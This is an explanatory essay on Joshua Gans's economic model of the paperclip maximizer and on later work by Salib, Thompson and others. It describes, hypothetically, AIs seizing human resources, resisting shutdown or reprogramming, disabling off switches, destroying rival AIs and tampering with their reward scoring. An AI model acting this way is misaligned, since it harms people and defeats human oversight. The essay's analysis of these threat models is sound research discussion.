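# Joshua Gans's "Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence" and the paperclip problem

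## The paperclip argument and Gans's economic model of it

The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in 2003 to illustrate how a very capable machine with a harmless-looking goal could end up destroying humanity. In 2017 Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, turned the story into a formal model of how much such an AI would take from people and what would stop it. Gans calls the worst case, where the AI takes every available resource, the paperclip apocalypse. He derives conditions under which it happens, and argues that an AI that could only take everything by building a more powerful AI would choose not to build one.

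### Bostrom's thought experiment

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds at nearly everything, including social skills. He argued that intelligence does not determine a machine's goals, so a superintelligence's supreme goal could be serving humanity or just making paperclips. In his paperclip example, well-meaning programmers make a bad mistake in designing the machine's goals, and it turns the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the AI starts out managing production in a factory. According to the reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), paperclips suit the example because they carry little apparent danger or emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

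An AI that can learn and is clever enough will find ways to turn almost any material, including houses and farmland, into paperclips or machinery for making them. This causes harm because the goal gives the AI no reason to care that people are using those things. Gans (2018) explained in *AI and the paperclip problem*, published on the economics site VoxEU, that a single-minded AI would also realise that people might stop it from achieving its goal, so it would start to protect its own survival. It would then have two reasons to fight humans, who hold resources it could use and might also turn it off.

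The paperclip maximizer would resist being reprogrammed as hard as it resists shutdown, and for much the same reason. Bostrom argued that an agent whose top goal is X will judge any proposed change of goal by how much X it leads to, and an agent that stops wanting X will generally bring about less of it. He also concluded from this that people could count on a superintelligence that starts out friendly to stay that way, or at least not to rid itself of its friendliness on purpose.

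Bostrom calls this difficulty the control problem. It arises when someone switches on an agent that has different interests from their own, wants more than they would let it have, and has more power than they do. Its builders can try to limit what it can do or shape what it wants. Either way, they have to succeed before it becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it could subvert any method a less intelligent person had devised.

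### Why an economist took it up

To an economist, the paperclip problem looks like an extreme case of the familiar principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act on its behalf, although the agent has goals of its own. Shareholders, for example, rely on managers. The usual remedies are performance pay, monitoring, and contracts that specify what the agent must do. These work tolerably, which is mostly good enough for a firm, since a manager who pads expenses only costs the shareholders some money.

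In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) rejected these tools for this case. He wrote that they are imperfect in theory as well as in practice and cannot eliminate large-scale risks. The only reliable way to prevent a powerful agent from doing harm is to take away its agency altogether, which for a superintelligence means never switching it on.

In *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), the Digitopoly blog post that announced the paper, Gans worried that incentives are hard to align and that some random engineer could easily activate the machine. If Bostrom's argument is right, disaster is only a matter of time, through paperclips or something else. But Gans suspected that everyone was missing something obvious, and he thought economics or game theory should be able to formalise the argument and find out whether they were.

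Gans posted *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* on the preprint server arXiv in November 2017, and the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, circulated it as a working paper in February 2018. The VoxEU column followed on 10 June 2018, and the journal *AI & Society* published Gans's article in 2026 (volume 41, issue 4). The description of the model below follows the February 2018 text (Gans 2018).

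### The jungle economy

Gans starts from *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein 2007), which describes an economy without property rights. Economic theory mostly treats activity as voluntary and leaves out the use of power, as Richter and Rubinstein (2024) note in a chapter that restates the paper under the same title. In the jungle, every agent has a place in a known order of strength, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has. An equilibrium is an allocation in which no agent both wants and is able to take what a weaker agent holds. In the simplest example, there are as many houses as people, and each person can live in only one. The strongest person gets their favourite house, the next strongest gets their favourite among the rest, and so on. Piccione and Rubinstein built the model partly to expose some of the rhetoric in standard theory, since the jungle equilibrium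 is efficient in the same sense for which economists praise markets.

Gans puts all of humanity and one AI into this jungle. The humans form a continuum, with strength $s$ running from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and the human with strength $s$ holds $f(s)$ resources. Total resources, $X$, are everyone's holdings plus whatever nobody holds. The AI begins with nothing. Its utility from $x$ units of resources is $\pi_A(x;\theta)$, in effect the number of paperclips it makes, where $\theta$ describes its production technology. Any agent can take everything from anyone weaker.

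Now suppose that the AI is stronger than every human and that, even with all of $X$, it could still turn a little more into extra paperclips. Under Proposition 1, there is then exactly one equilibrium, in which the AI has everything. Gans omits the proof as trivial, which is fair, because the AI can take anything a human holds and use it to make more paperclips.

Piccione and Rubinstein had already ruled out this case by limiting how much each agent in their jungle can consume. They remark that without such limits the equilibrium would be "uninteresting", because the strongest agent would get everything. Proposition 1 is that case with a paperclip maximizer as the strongest agent, so it adds no evidence that a takeover would happen. It is useful because it isolates the two assumptions behind the takeover result, that the AI is the strongest agent and that it never has enough. An AI that could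 use only part of $X$ would leave the rest to humans, however strong it was.

Bostrom argues, and Gans repeats, that asking for a limited number of paperclips, say one million, would not stop the AI at that number. A careful reasoner never assigns zero probability to having miscounted, so the AI would make some more to be safe. If the order is for *exactly* one million, the AI would instead keep counting, converting matter into computing hardware to become more certain of the count, which could also consume everything. How much this matters depends on what the AI would give up for slightly more certainty, which the model does not determine. Gans assumes an unlimited appetite for paperclips and asks what it would take to satisfy it.

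### Turning anything into paperclips

An AI restricted to present technology would have a limited demand for resources. Paperclips need certain metals and some machinery, so the AI would have no use for forests or wheat. Past some point, more resources would add no paperclips, and the second premise of Proposition 1 would fail.

So Gans lets the AI invest in research. By spending an amount $\theta$ it can build a technology that draws on $r(\theta)$ resources in total, where $r$ never falls as spending rises but has diminishing returns. What remains for paperclips is $r(\theta) - \theta$. This is largest where

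$$r'(\theta) = 1,$$

that is, where the last unit spent on research opens up exactly one more unit of usable material. If research is still paying for itself when all of $X$ has become usable, the AI stops there, having spent the least that gets it to that point.

For example, let $X = 1$ and $r(\theta) = 2\sqrt{\theta}$. Spending a quarter of the world's resources on research makes all of them usable and leaves 0.75 for paperclips. If research is half as productive, with $r(\theta) = \sqrt{\theta}$, the AI again spends 0.25, but only half of all resources become usable. Even the strongest AI would have no use for the other half, so that half is safe from it.

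### Buying power

Gans next stops treating the AI's strength as given. A newly activated AI has a goal and an ability to learn, but no special means of taking things from people or of stopping people from taking things from it. He therefore sets its initial strength at $s = 0$ and assumes that it must pay to become stronger. It might spend on anything from inventive ways of trading to violence. Reaching strength $s$ costs $c(s)$, a function that never falls and is convex, so each further step costs at least as much as the one before.

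An AI of strength $y$ can take everything held by humans ranked below $y$. It therefore chooses $y$ to maximize

$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y).$$

The integral is the total resources the AI takes from humans, and $c(y)$ is the cost of gaining enough power to take them. The AI doesn't value power in itself, since its utility contains only paperclips. It seeks more power because that lets it take the resources of the next stronger human. A small increase in power brings in $f(y)$ and costs $c'(y)$ per unit of power.

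Proposition 2 gives two conditions, either of which is enough to send the AI all the way to $y = 1$:

- (i) $f'(s) \le c''(s)$ for all $s$, and $f(1) > c'(1)$;
- (ii) $f(s) > c'(s)$ for all $s$.

Condition (ii) requires every step up the ranking to gain the AI more than it costs. Condition (i) implies condition (ii), so Gans's result rests on that one requirement. To see why, call the difference between gain and cost, $f(s) - c'(s)$, the margin. Condition (i) requires that the margin never grow as the AI climbs and that it still be positive at the top, so it must also be positive at every earlier step.

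For the AI merely to *prefer* the top, even that is stronger than necessary. It could put up with a loss-making stretch in the middle of the ranking if the holdings near the top made up for it. The trouble is paying for the journey. An AI that starts with nothing has to fund each increase in strength out of what it has already taken, and Gans writes this as

$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds > c(y + dy),$$

meaning that the holdings of everyone below $y$ must cover the cost of becoming slightly stronger than $y$. At the very bottom there are no such holdings yet, so the first step has to be free, with $c(0) = 0$. Gans observes that philosophers usually fill this gap with persuasion or trade, through which the AI gets its start. Once it has one, condition (ii) takes care of the rest, because an AI that gains on every step is never short of funds for the next.

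The requirement matters when the weak own very little. Suppose that holdings rise with strength, $f(s) = 2s$, so that they still add up to 1, and that strength costs $c(s) = s/2$. At the top, the AI would have taken 1 and spent 0.5, a clear gain. At rank 0.25, though, it would have taken about 0.06 and spent 0.125. It doesn't break even until it outranks half of humanity, so it can't get started without a loan. Unowned resources could serve as that loan, but Gans leaves them out when he discusses power, although he counts them in $X$ at the outset.

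### A worked example

Let every human hold the same amount, $f(s) = 1$, with total resources of 1. Each step up the ranking then gains 1, and only the cost of strength varies.

If $c(s) = s^2/4$, the marginal cost is $s/2$, which never exceeds one half, so the AI goes to $y = 1$ and takes everything. It spends 0.25 on power and keeps 0.75 for paperclips. If strength costs four times as much, $c(s) = s^2$, the marginal cost is $2s$, which reaches 1 at $s = 0.5$. The AI stops at $y = 0.5$, and the stronger half of humanity keeps its half of the world. The AI could go further and still take more than it spends at any rank below the top, but it would have less left for paperclips, and none at $y = 1$.

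| Cost of strength $s$ | Strength chosen | Taken from humans | Spent on power | Left for paperclips | Left to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s^2/4$ | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| $s^2/2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $s^2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| $5s^2$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The outcome depends entirely on the cost curve. People who fear the paperclip apocalypse presumably think that superintelligence makes power easy to acquire, while skeptics may think that the last few ranks (armies, say) would be prohibitively hard to overcome. Gans offers no estimate of $c$, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one.

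Gans also solves the research problem and the power problem separately, although the AI needs both solutions, since there is no point in seizing forests it can't use. In the versions of the two examples that require less investment, making everything usable takes 0.25, and so does becoming strong enough to seize it. Each investment on its own has slack, because the last step takes only half of what it gains. If the two simply add up, they take the whole gain. The AI still just reaches the top, with 0.5 left for paperclips, but it would stop short if either research or strength required any more.

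### What the model leaves out

Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that their notion of power is crude. They don't explain where strength comes from, exercising it uses up no resources, and agents cannot form coalitions. Gans partly addresses the first point, since his AI has to use resources to gain strength, but he keeps the other two simplifications. Because using strength consumes no resources, war damage never reduces what the AI seizes. A million people at rank 0.4 cannot resist an AI at rank 0.41 because they cannot combine, which is how humans have usually dealt with anyone stronger than each of them individually. People also don't respond in other ways, such as hiding what they own or arming themselves as the AI grows stronger. These simplifications make a takeover easier in the model, although a fuller treatment of coalitions might also give the AI some human allies.

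The formula for choosing $y$ also omits any loss to those stronger than the AI. If the AI stops at $y = 0.5$ with a stock of 0.25, half of humanity is still stronger than it, and in a jungle any of those people could take its stock. The stopping point holds only if they have no use for more. Piccione and Rubinstein impose that kind of limit on consumption, but Gans never states one for his humans. Without such a limit, it is also unclear why the strong humans had not already taken everything from the weak ones before the AI arrived. An AI that expected to lose its stock would have a further reason to keep gaining power. Gans mentions self-protection as a motive for gaining power but doesn't include it in the formula.

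In these equations, the AI also acquires strength $y$ with certainty, at a cost of $c(y)$, and remains the same agent with the same goal. Gans thinks it more likely that an AI would have to learn how to take things from people, and his argument that it would restrain itself depends on what that learning involves.

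## Why the AI would refuse to build a more powerful AI

Gans thinks an AI would have to build a second AI to learn how to take things from people, and could not control the one it built. He starts from an argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1966 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Gans describes this in economic terms as a form of creative destruction, in which the AI improves by building a better AI. A paperclip maximizer would welcome that as long as the better AI helped it make more paperclips.

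### Two assumptions about self-improvement

Gans's first assumption, A1, is that an AI can improve itself only by using one or more other AIs with targeted goals. He bases this on the division of labour. Charles Babbage proposed in 1832 that people should specialise in mental work as they do in manual work, and Gans cites Herbert Simon (1996) and Joel Sobel (1992) for fuller accounts of why it helps to split a cognitive task among independent systems with clear subgoals. So a paperclip maximizer might build one AI to turn wood into metal suitable for paperclips, and another to attack and demolish buildings for their metal. Gans counts the first project as research and the second as power accumulation.

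The division of labour supports a weaker claim than A1. Gans accepts that a paperclip maximizer could do both jobs itself, only more slowly and less well, whereas A1 rules that out.

The second assumption, A2, is that gaining power requires power-accumulation capabilities. This rules out an AI picking up power as a by-product of research, though it sounds like a tautology. If both assumptions hold, a paperclip maximizer that wants more power has to build and switch on a power-accumulation AI, which specializes in gaining the ability to take resources from others.

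### When switching on an AI is dangerous

Bostrom described the control problem in words, and Gans turns it into a definition that applies to AIs as well as to people. An initial agent with strength $s$ can switch on a new AI, $A$, with strength $s_A$. The initial agent has a control problem if all of these hold:

- Different interests: $\pi_A(\mathbf{x}) \neq \pi_s(\mathbf{x})$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the allocation of resources among all agents. The two agents value allocations differently.
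- A large appetite: $x_A^* > \int_0^s f(t)\,dt$, where $x_A^*$ is the amount of resources that would suit the new AI best. It wants more than the initial agent and everyone weaker hold between them.
- Superior power: $s_A > s$.

An initial agent who switches on such an AI ends up losing everything to it in the jungle equilibrium.

These conditions are harder to meet for some initial agents than for others. If all humans hold equal amounts and total resources are 1, a person in the middle of the ranking has a control problem only with an AI that wants more than half of the world's resources and is stronger than half of humanity. A paperclip maximizer that has just been switched on has $s = 0$. The integral is then zero, so the new AI meets the appetite condition if it wants any resources and the power condition if it has any power. (The paperclip maximizer's own stock should arguably count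 as well, but a power-accumulation AI would want more than that.) Any AI that is good at taking things from people meets both conditions, so whether there is a control problem depends on whether its interests differ from those of the AI that built it.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or tell the human about the plan and let her decide whether to press the off switch.

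Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead without asking is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot asks, a rational human will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so asking is worth 6 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human this incentive is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way.

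The incentive shrinks as the human makes more mistakes. If she chose wrongly more than four times in ten, the robot in this example would do better to go ahead without asking. A robot that is certain the plan is good has nothing to learn from her, so even a small chance that she presses the switch by mistake gives it a reason to disable the switch. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. A follow-up, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), changes the game so that the robot must estimate the human's preferences from what she communicates. There too, if the human isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

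Gans sees no control problem in the result, because the robot and the human have the same interests. A paperclip maximizer doesn't care what the human wants. If she switches it off, it learns nothing that matters to it and makes no more paperclips.

The same goes for an off switch held by a paperclip maximizer. In the Digitopoly post, Gans imagined the maximizer building an independent "Terminator AI" to seize resources and keeping the off switch for itself. The Terminator AI might become more intelligent than its maker, and it would have as much reason to see its maker as a threat as the maximizer has to see humans as one.

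### Proposition 3

Gans's main result, Proposition 3, is that under A1 and A2, an AI that isn't itself a power-accumulation AI won't switch one on. He proves it by comparing what the paperclip maximizer gets if it switches one on with what it gets if it doesn't.

The paperclip maximizer has a strength of 0. A power-accumulation AI's only goal, once it is on, is to maximize its power, so it spends every resource it has on getting more. It is stronger than the paperclip maximizer, which can't make it hand anything over. Even a rule that forced the power-accumulation AI to hand over whatever it didn't need would not help, because it would need everything. The paperclip maximizer would end up making no paperclips. It can make some if it never builds the power-accumulation AI, so it doesn't build one.

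The worked example with equal holdings and a cost of $s^2/4$ shows why the rule about leftovers is useless. An AI that wanted power only to make paperclips would stop at $s = 1$, where it outranks every human, and have 0.75 left to make them with. An AI that wanted power for its own sake would spend the remaining 0.75 to reach $s = 2$, even though there would be nobody left to take anything from.

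Proposition 3 doesn't depend on the conditions in Proposition 2, under which an AI finds it worthwhile to take everything. A power-accumulation AI that could rob only the weakest agents would still endanger its maker, because its maker is one of them. Gans adds that if those conditions do hold, an initial agent of any strength faces the same danger, because the new AI will eventually outrank it.

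The proof is valid, but its most important premise is the goal that Gans gives the power-accumulation AI. Earlier in the paper, AIs wanted power to make paperclips. This one wants only power, so Gans assumes the difference of interests, and his conclusion depends on whether the paperclip maximizer could have given the new AI a better goal.

### Why research AIs are safe to switch on

A research AI also has different interests from its maker and may want a lot of resources. But it has no power, so it doesn't pose a control problem. The paperclip maximizer can give it a budget and refuse to give it more.

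The research AI might still be dangerous if it built a power-accumulation AI for its own purposes. Gans rules this out with Proposition 3, which applies to every AI without power, whatever its goal. A research AI that built a power-accumulation AI would lose its research budget to the new AI, just as the paperclip maximizer would lose its wire. The paperclip maximizer can work this out in advance, so it switches the research AI on.

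The AI may then learn to make paperclips out of wood, but it has no way to seize the wood. Gans concludes that anyone who switches on a paperclip maximizer will know it can remain under control.

### What protects a powerless AI

Gans doesn't check whether the "positive number" of paperclips follows from the rules of his own model, and it doesn't. In a jungle economy, an AI with no strength is weaker than practically everyone, so any human who wants its wire can take it. In equilibrium the AI keeps only what no human has a use for, which may be nothing. If it keeps nothing, it would end up with zero paperclips whether or not it built the more powerful AI, and the proof would give it no reason to refuse.

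Trade doesn't solve this. Gans earlier lists "innovative ways of trading for resources" among the technologies that make an AI stronger. If skill at trading is a form of power, then under A2 an AI that turns down power must also turn down that skill. If skill at trading isn't a form of power, the AI can trade, but a stronger human has no reason to pay for what he can simply take.

The obvious repair is to add a state that protects everyone's property, including the AI's. If the police can stop anyone below a certain strength, a power-accumulation AI below that threshold can't take anything from anyone, so it is useless to the paperclip maximizer. One above the threshold can rob both humans and its maker. The paperclip maximizer never gains by building such an AI and may lose everything, so it still refuses. But the argument now depends on property law, which the jungle economy was designed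 to do without. It is also less general, because the new AI has to be able to defeat the state before its maker needs to fear it.

Gans comes close to this in his conclusion, where he mentions proposals to bar AIs from owning property. He suggests that such schemes might enforce themselves, since AIs might benefit more from the protection of property rights than from getting round them. But an AI that can't own anything has no property rights to protect it, and at best would have a human owner whose rights covered the wire.

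### Can trade leave humans worse off?

Gans argues that if AIs remain powerless, they can acquire resources only through voluntary trade, so humans "cannot be made worse off" by a paperclip maximizer.

That claim is reasonable for people who trade with the AI, provided it doesn't deceive them. A farmer who sells it her land presumably prefers the money. But if the AI keeps outbidding farmers for land, food becomes more expensive, and a tenant with no land to sell pays more and gets nothing in return. Standard trade theory would still predict a gain for humans as a group, since the landowners gain more than the tenants lose. For nobody to be worse off, though, someone would have to compensate the tenants, and nothing in the model makes anyone do so.

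People who live by selling their labour could lose in the same way, even if no AI steals from them. In the American Enterprise Institute interview *5 quick questions for economist Anton Korinek*, Korinek explains that comparative advantage allows trade that benefits both sides but doesn't guarantee that people can make a living from it. Once AI can do all human work, he says, wages may fall too low to live on. According to the Darden School of Business's *The rise of artificially intelligent agents*, Korinek treats both people and intelligent machines as goal-oriented entities that use up scarce resources, and he expects life to become unlivable for most people unless someone takes corrective action.

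A paperclip factory that pollutes a river harms people without taking their holdings, whereas people in Gans's jungle model lose out only when someone stronger takes what they have. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) treats pollution by an AI as similar to theft, because it reduces the value of resources that people use and the AI doesn't pay them for the loss. Gans's result is some comfort here, because a government could at least fine or shut down a powerless AI.

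Prices can also fail to allocate resources productively when machines reproduce. The survey chapter *An Economy of AI Agents*, prepared in 2025 for a handbook on the economics of transformative AI, covers a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which machines can produce either goods for humans or copies of themselves. The price system fails in this model if buyers can't perfectly distinguish working machines from "mutants" that multiply faster. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, quoted in the blog post *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, go further and argue that gradual progress in AI could eventually disempower humanity without any coordinated power-seeking. Proposition 3 doesn't protect against that because it rules out only a certain kind of power-seeking.

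### Humans who want powerful AI

Proposition 3 applies only to AIs. In his VoxEU column, Gans warned that people who deliberately build power-seeking AIs may endanger humanity more than a paperclip maximizer would. These people would face the same control problem, and careful ones would hold back for the same reason. But Gans's AI is superintelligent, meaning it understands how to improve itself and everything that would follow from doing so, and there is no reason to assume that everyone with a computer has that understanding.

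Reckless humans would also weaken the AI's reason for restraint. If a paperclip maximizer expects someone to build a power-accumulation AI eventually, it can expect to lose its resources whether or not it builds one first.

Gans (2025), in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, concludes that a responsible developer could not keep dangerous AI off the market. He took up the question after the board of OpenAI, a company with a stated aim of developing AI for the public good, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and was then itself replaced. His model makes assumptions that favor such a developer, namely that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is dangerous in an unrestricted form, that a safe version is possible, and that some funders will sacrifice profit to get it.

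In *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*, Gans explains the reasoning without the mathematics. The socially minded developer wants as little unrestricted AGI in use as possible, but it has to break even. A for-profit firm without competitors would sell both safe and unrestricted versions and charge more for the unrestricted one, so it would earn more than a developer that sold only the safe one. The for-profit firm therefore has more to gain from reaching AGI first, and probably will.

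Winning the race wouldn't necessarily help the socially minded developer either. A for-profit rival that couldn't recover its costs against competition would stay out, leaving no unrestricted AGI. Gans thinks it more likely that the rival would enter anyway and sell only the unrestricted version. If the developer then sold its safe product cheaply, the rival would have to cut its price and more unrestricted AGI would be used, while a high price for the safe product would change nothing. A developer that foresees this has little reason to race hard. The abstract of the working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, was blunter than the published one. It used the phrase "neither the incentive nor ability" where the journal version cites a prohibitive financial cost. Gans suggests a global, government-run effort.

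### An AI that already has power

Gans's AI refuses to build a more powerful AI because it starts out weak. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, considers an AI that is already strong enough to control any AI it builds, so Proposition 3 does not apply to it. This AI does not care about human welfare, but Thompson argues that it would usually not take everything, because people produce things it wants and would produce less if it ruined them.

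In his model, an AI that rules alone chooses between stealing everything now and taxing people indefinitely. Let $S$ be what it gets from stealing in the first year, $s$ what it gets in each later year from people who have little reason to work, and $T$ the yearly tax. Let $\delta$ be the weight it gives to next year's income compared with this year's. Taxing is better when

$$\delta(S - s) \ge S - T.$$

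If stealing brings in 100 in the first year and 10 a year afterwards, while a tax brings in 40 every year, the AI will tax people as long as $\delta$ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be that patient. The same inequality applies where several AIs rule different territories and people can move part of their production to a territory whose AI takes less.

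Thompson also considers an AI that gets only one chance to steal. People can then refuse to produce more than they need to live on, which leaves the AI nothing worth stealing. If it wants more, it has to pay for goods before they are produced. He adapts this case from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. On Thompson's account, the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

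All of this assumes that the AI does better by letting people keep producing. Thompson justifies this by comparative advantage. An AI that is better than people at everything might still leave zinc production to them and save its own effort for harder problems. But people use land and energy. If the AI could make more than 40 a year from those resources once the people were gone, it would take everything, however patient it was. Thompson also discusses an AI that needs nothing from humans, and suggests that people could bribe it to do less damage, but it is hard to see what they could offer it.

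Even when Thompson's argument works, people end up with much less than in Gans's model, where they keep whatever they don't choose to sell. He acknowledges that the same logic covers enslavement, since a patient AI would give its slaves food, health care and education for as long as these raised their output.

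## Whether the AI could avoid the control problem

Under Proposition 3, a paperclip maximizer must either stay weak or lose everything to an AI that wants only power. A superintelligent machine would presumably look for a better option, such as trying to build a stronger AI that also wants paperclips or making itself stronger without building another agent. Gans considers both ideas near the end of his paper.

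In December 2017, a month after Gans posted the paper, a review of the year's AI safety research discussed it in one paragraph. The reviewer liked the economic formalism and was interested in the main argument, that the first human-level AIs might not improve themselves rapidly because they couldn't trust the power-seeking specialists they would need. But the reviewer doubted that they would need such specialists, arguing that even if an AI had to build separate agents for separate tasks, it could give them specialized abilities and the same goal. The reviewer did see some hope in the possibility that people might build an AI clever enough to see that it can't improve itself safely, and that progress would stop there, but advised against relying on this.

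Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, returned to the question in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024, first posted in May 2023), which defends Gans's general idea on different grounds. In a footnote, Salib calls Gans's paper "excellent" and describes it as the only previous academic work to investigate formally whether AIs that could improve themselves would have a reason to. He then names two strong assumptions it makes. One is that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower AIs specialized in accumulating power. The other is that it can't solve the alignment problem, meaning that it can't get a more capable AI to pursue the goals it intends. Salib cites the 2017 review for the view that both assumptions are highly debatable, and suggests that this may be why Gans's paper started no debate.

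Salib overstates the assumption about specialists, since Gans's AI can also improve itself by building research AIs. The assumption about alignment comes from the goal Gans gives the power-accumulation AI, not from A1 or A2.

### Giving the new AI the same goal

People have a control problem largely because they can't write down everything they care about. A paperclip maximizer seems better off, because its goal is already written in code that it could copy into a new AI. The new AI would then seize the world's resources and make paperclips, as its maker wanted. Because the two would have the same interests, there would be no control problem under Gans's definition, however strong the new AI became.

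One answer is that a goal may not sit in a separate module that an AI can unplug and reuse. Gans instead bases his answer on contractibility, economists' term for the extent to which parties to a contract can spell out what they want. He imagines the paperclip maximizer building a power-accumulation AI whose goal is to become strong enough to seize resources and then hand them over. Once it has done so, it has no further purpose. It could keep using its power on its maker's behalf, or pass on the technology and switch itself off.

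Switching off is irreversible, though, so the new AI will stay on if it thinks there is any chance that its maker will still need it. It will also keep accumulating power if it thinks there is any chance that it will need more, using resources that its maker wanted for paperclips. The two AIs therefore have different interests after all, and the new one is stronger. Bostrom makes the same point about an AI given an order for a million paperclips, and here the paperclip maximizer is in the position of the disappointed customer.

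The argument works for an AI that has to make certain of finishing a job, but not for one that simply wants paperclips. In the earlier example with equal holdings and a cost of $s^2/4$, an AI that has taken everything has 0.75 left. Suppose it sees one chance in a thousand that it will lose this stock unless it acquires more power. If every unit of resources makes the same number of paperclips, an AI that wants paperclips will give up at most 0.00075 for the protection, because resources used for power can't go into paperclips. Its maker would make the same choice. Gans has shown that a badly written job description brings the control problem back, but an exact copy of the maker's goal isn't a job description. He also allows that it is hard to dismiss the idea that an AI would be somewhat better than a human at controlling another AI.

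### When two paperclip makers are rivals

Salib has a better reply to the copying objection. He calls the original machine AI1 and the more capable one it builds AI2. (These are unrelated to Gans's assumptions A1 and A2.) In his simplest case, AI1 tells AI2 to collect the world's steel, and discovers its mistake when AI2 starts taking apart the hardware that AI1 runs on. AI1 tries to disable AI2, but AI2 has a reason to protect itself and destroys AI1. This is close to Gans's story, since AI1 gave AI2 a goal different from its own.

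Now suppose that AI1 copies its objective function, the formula that scores a machine during training, and that this formula gives AI1 credit only for paperclips AI1 makes. In the copy, AI2 gets credit only for paperclips AI2 makes. The two machines' interests conflict even though their code is identical, because any wire one machine uses is unavailable to the other. AI2 is more capable, so it will do best by getting rid of AI1.

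Gans's equations fit this case better than his discussion of contracts does. He makes the AI's utility depend on the resources it holds itself. Two AIs with that utility function value the same allocation differently, so they meet his condition about different interests. Bostrom's maximizer wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, which most readers would take to include those made by others.

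Salib concedes in a footnote that the rivalry disappears if both machines get credit for every paperclip in the universe. In the example above, AI2 might leave AI1 with nothing and turn the remaining 0.75 into paperclips. AI1 has lost everything if it counts only its own output, but if it counts all paperclips, this outcome achieves its goal, and it should build AI2 even knowing that AI2 will dismantle it for parts.

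Salib thinks the self-centered version is more likely because of how training works. Rewarding a machine whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would teach it very little, since most of the rewards would have nothing to do with its own behavior. It learns faster when the reward depends on what it does. That is a fair point about training, but a machine that learns only from its own paperclips could still come to want paperclips in general.

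### Learned goals

AI1 could try to prevent the rivalry by connecting AI2 to its own objective function, so that the same code on the same machine scores them both. Salib argues that even this wouldn't guarantee that they have the same goals, because AI1's goal may not be to maximize its objective function. Training reinforces whatever behavior scores well, so an AI may learn a goal that correlates with the intended one but differs from it, which AI researchers call goal misgeneralization.

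Salib compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favors whatever spreads an organism's genes, but people want food and sex, and they kept wanting them after Darwin explained where those desires came from. He asks how many people would agree to stop caring whether they starve in exchange for descendants who are 20% more fertile.

In the same way, a machine rewarded for bending metal into paperclips may learn to value the bending. If such a machine, AI1, trains AI2 with the same objective function, AI2 may discover that casting paperclips is more efficient and learn to value casting. Paperclip production then rises, but by AI1's values this is a disaster, because AI2 is using up metal that AI1 could bend. AI1 will try to stop AI2 if it can. AI2 can foresee that, so it has a reason to destroy AI1 first.

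Researchers have seen goal misgeneralization in much simpler machines. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI in a virtual world collected keys and used them to open locked chests. Its trainers rewarded it only for opening chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so every key it picked up let it open another chest. The trainers then put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless, and it still collected all of them before it opened the last chest. Although the reward was correct, the AI had learned to value keys at least as much as chests.

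This shows that training an AI with the right objective function doesn't guarantee that it learns the right goal. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligent trainer could achieve. Anyone who had varied the number of keys during training would probably have noticed the problem, and a superintelligence should be good at thinking of such variations. But the AI it was training would be more capable than itself, and might find strategies the trainer hadn't thought to test.

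Salib expects goal misgeneralization to be the usual outcome for capable AIs. In any training environment, many goals correlate with the intended one, so an AI will probably earn its earliest rewards by pursuing one of those, and further training will build on that start. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around. Thinking about breakfast is an easier way to decide what to do first thing in the morning than working out how many descendants each option will lead to. Finally, an AI that pursues its score directly may cheat, for instance by tampering with the software that calculates the score, and developers discard AIs they catch cheating.

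AI1 might try to copy what it values instead of the objective function it was trained on. It would first have to find its goals, which in a neural network are spread over billions of parameters. Salib wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to determine which subgoals an AI has. AI1 could easily copy the code for its objective function, but that function may not describe what it wants.

The example of bending and casting depends on AI1 having already learned the wrong goal. If AI1 wants paperclips, no matter who makes them or how, then a machine obsessed with casting them is very useful to it. AI1 still has to fear an AI2 that learns to value something other than paperclips. An AI2 that hoarded wire, as the AI in the experiment hoarded keys, could take over the world and make hardly any paperclips, and so could the steel collector.

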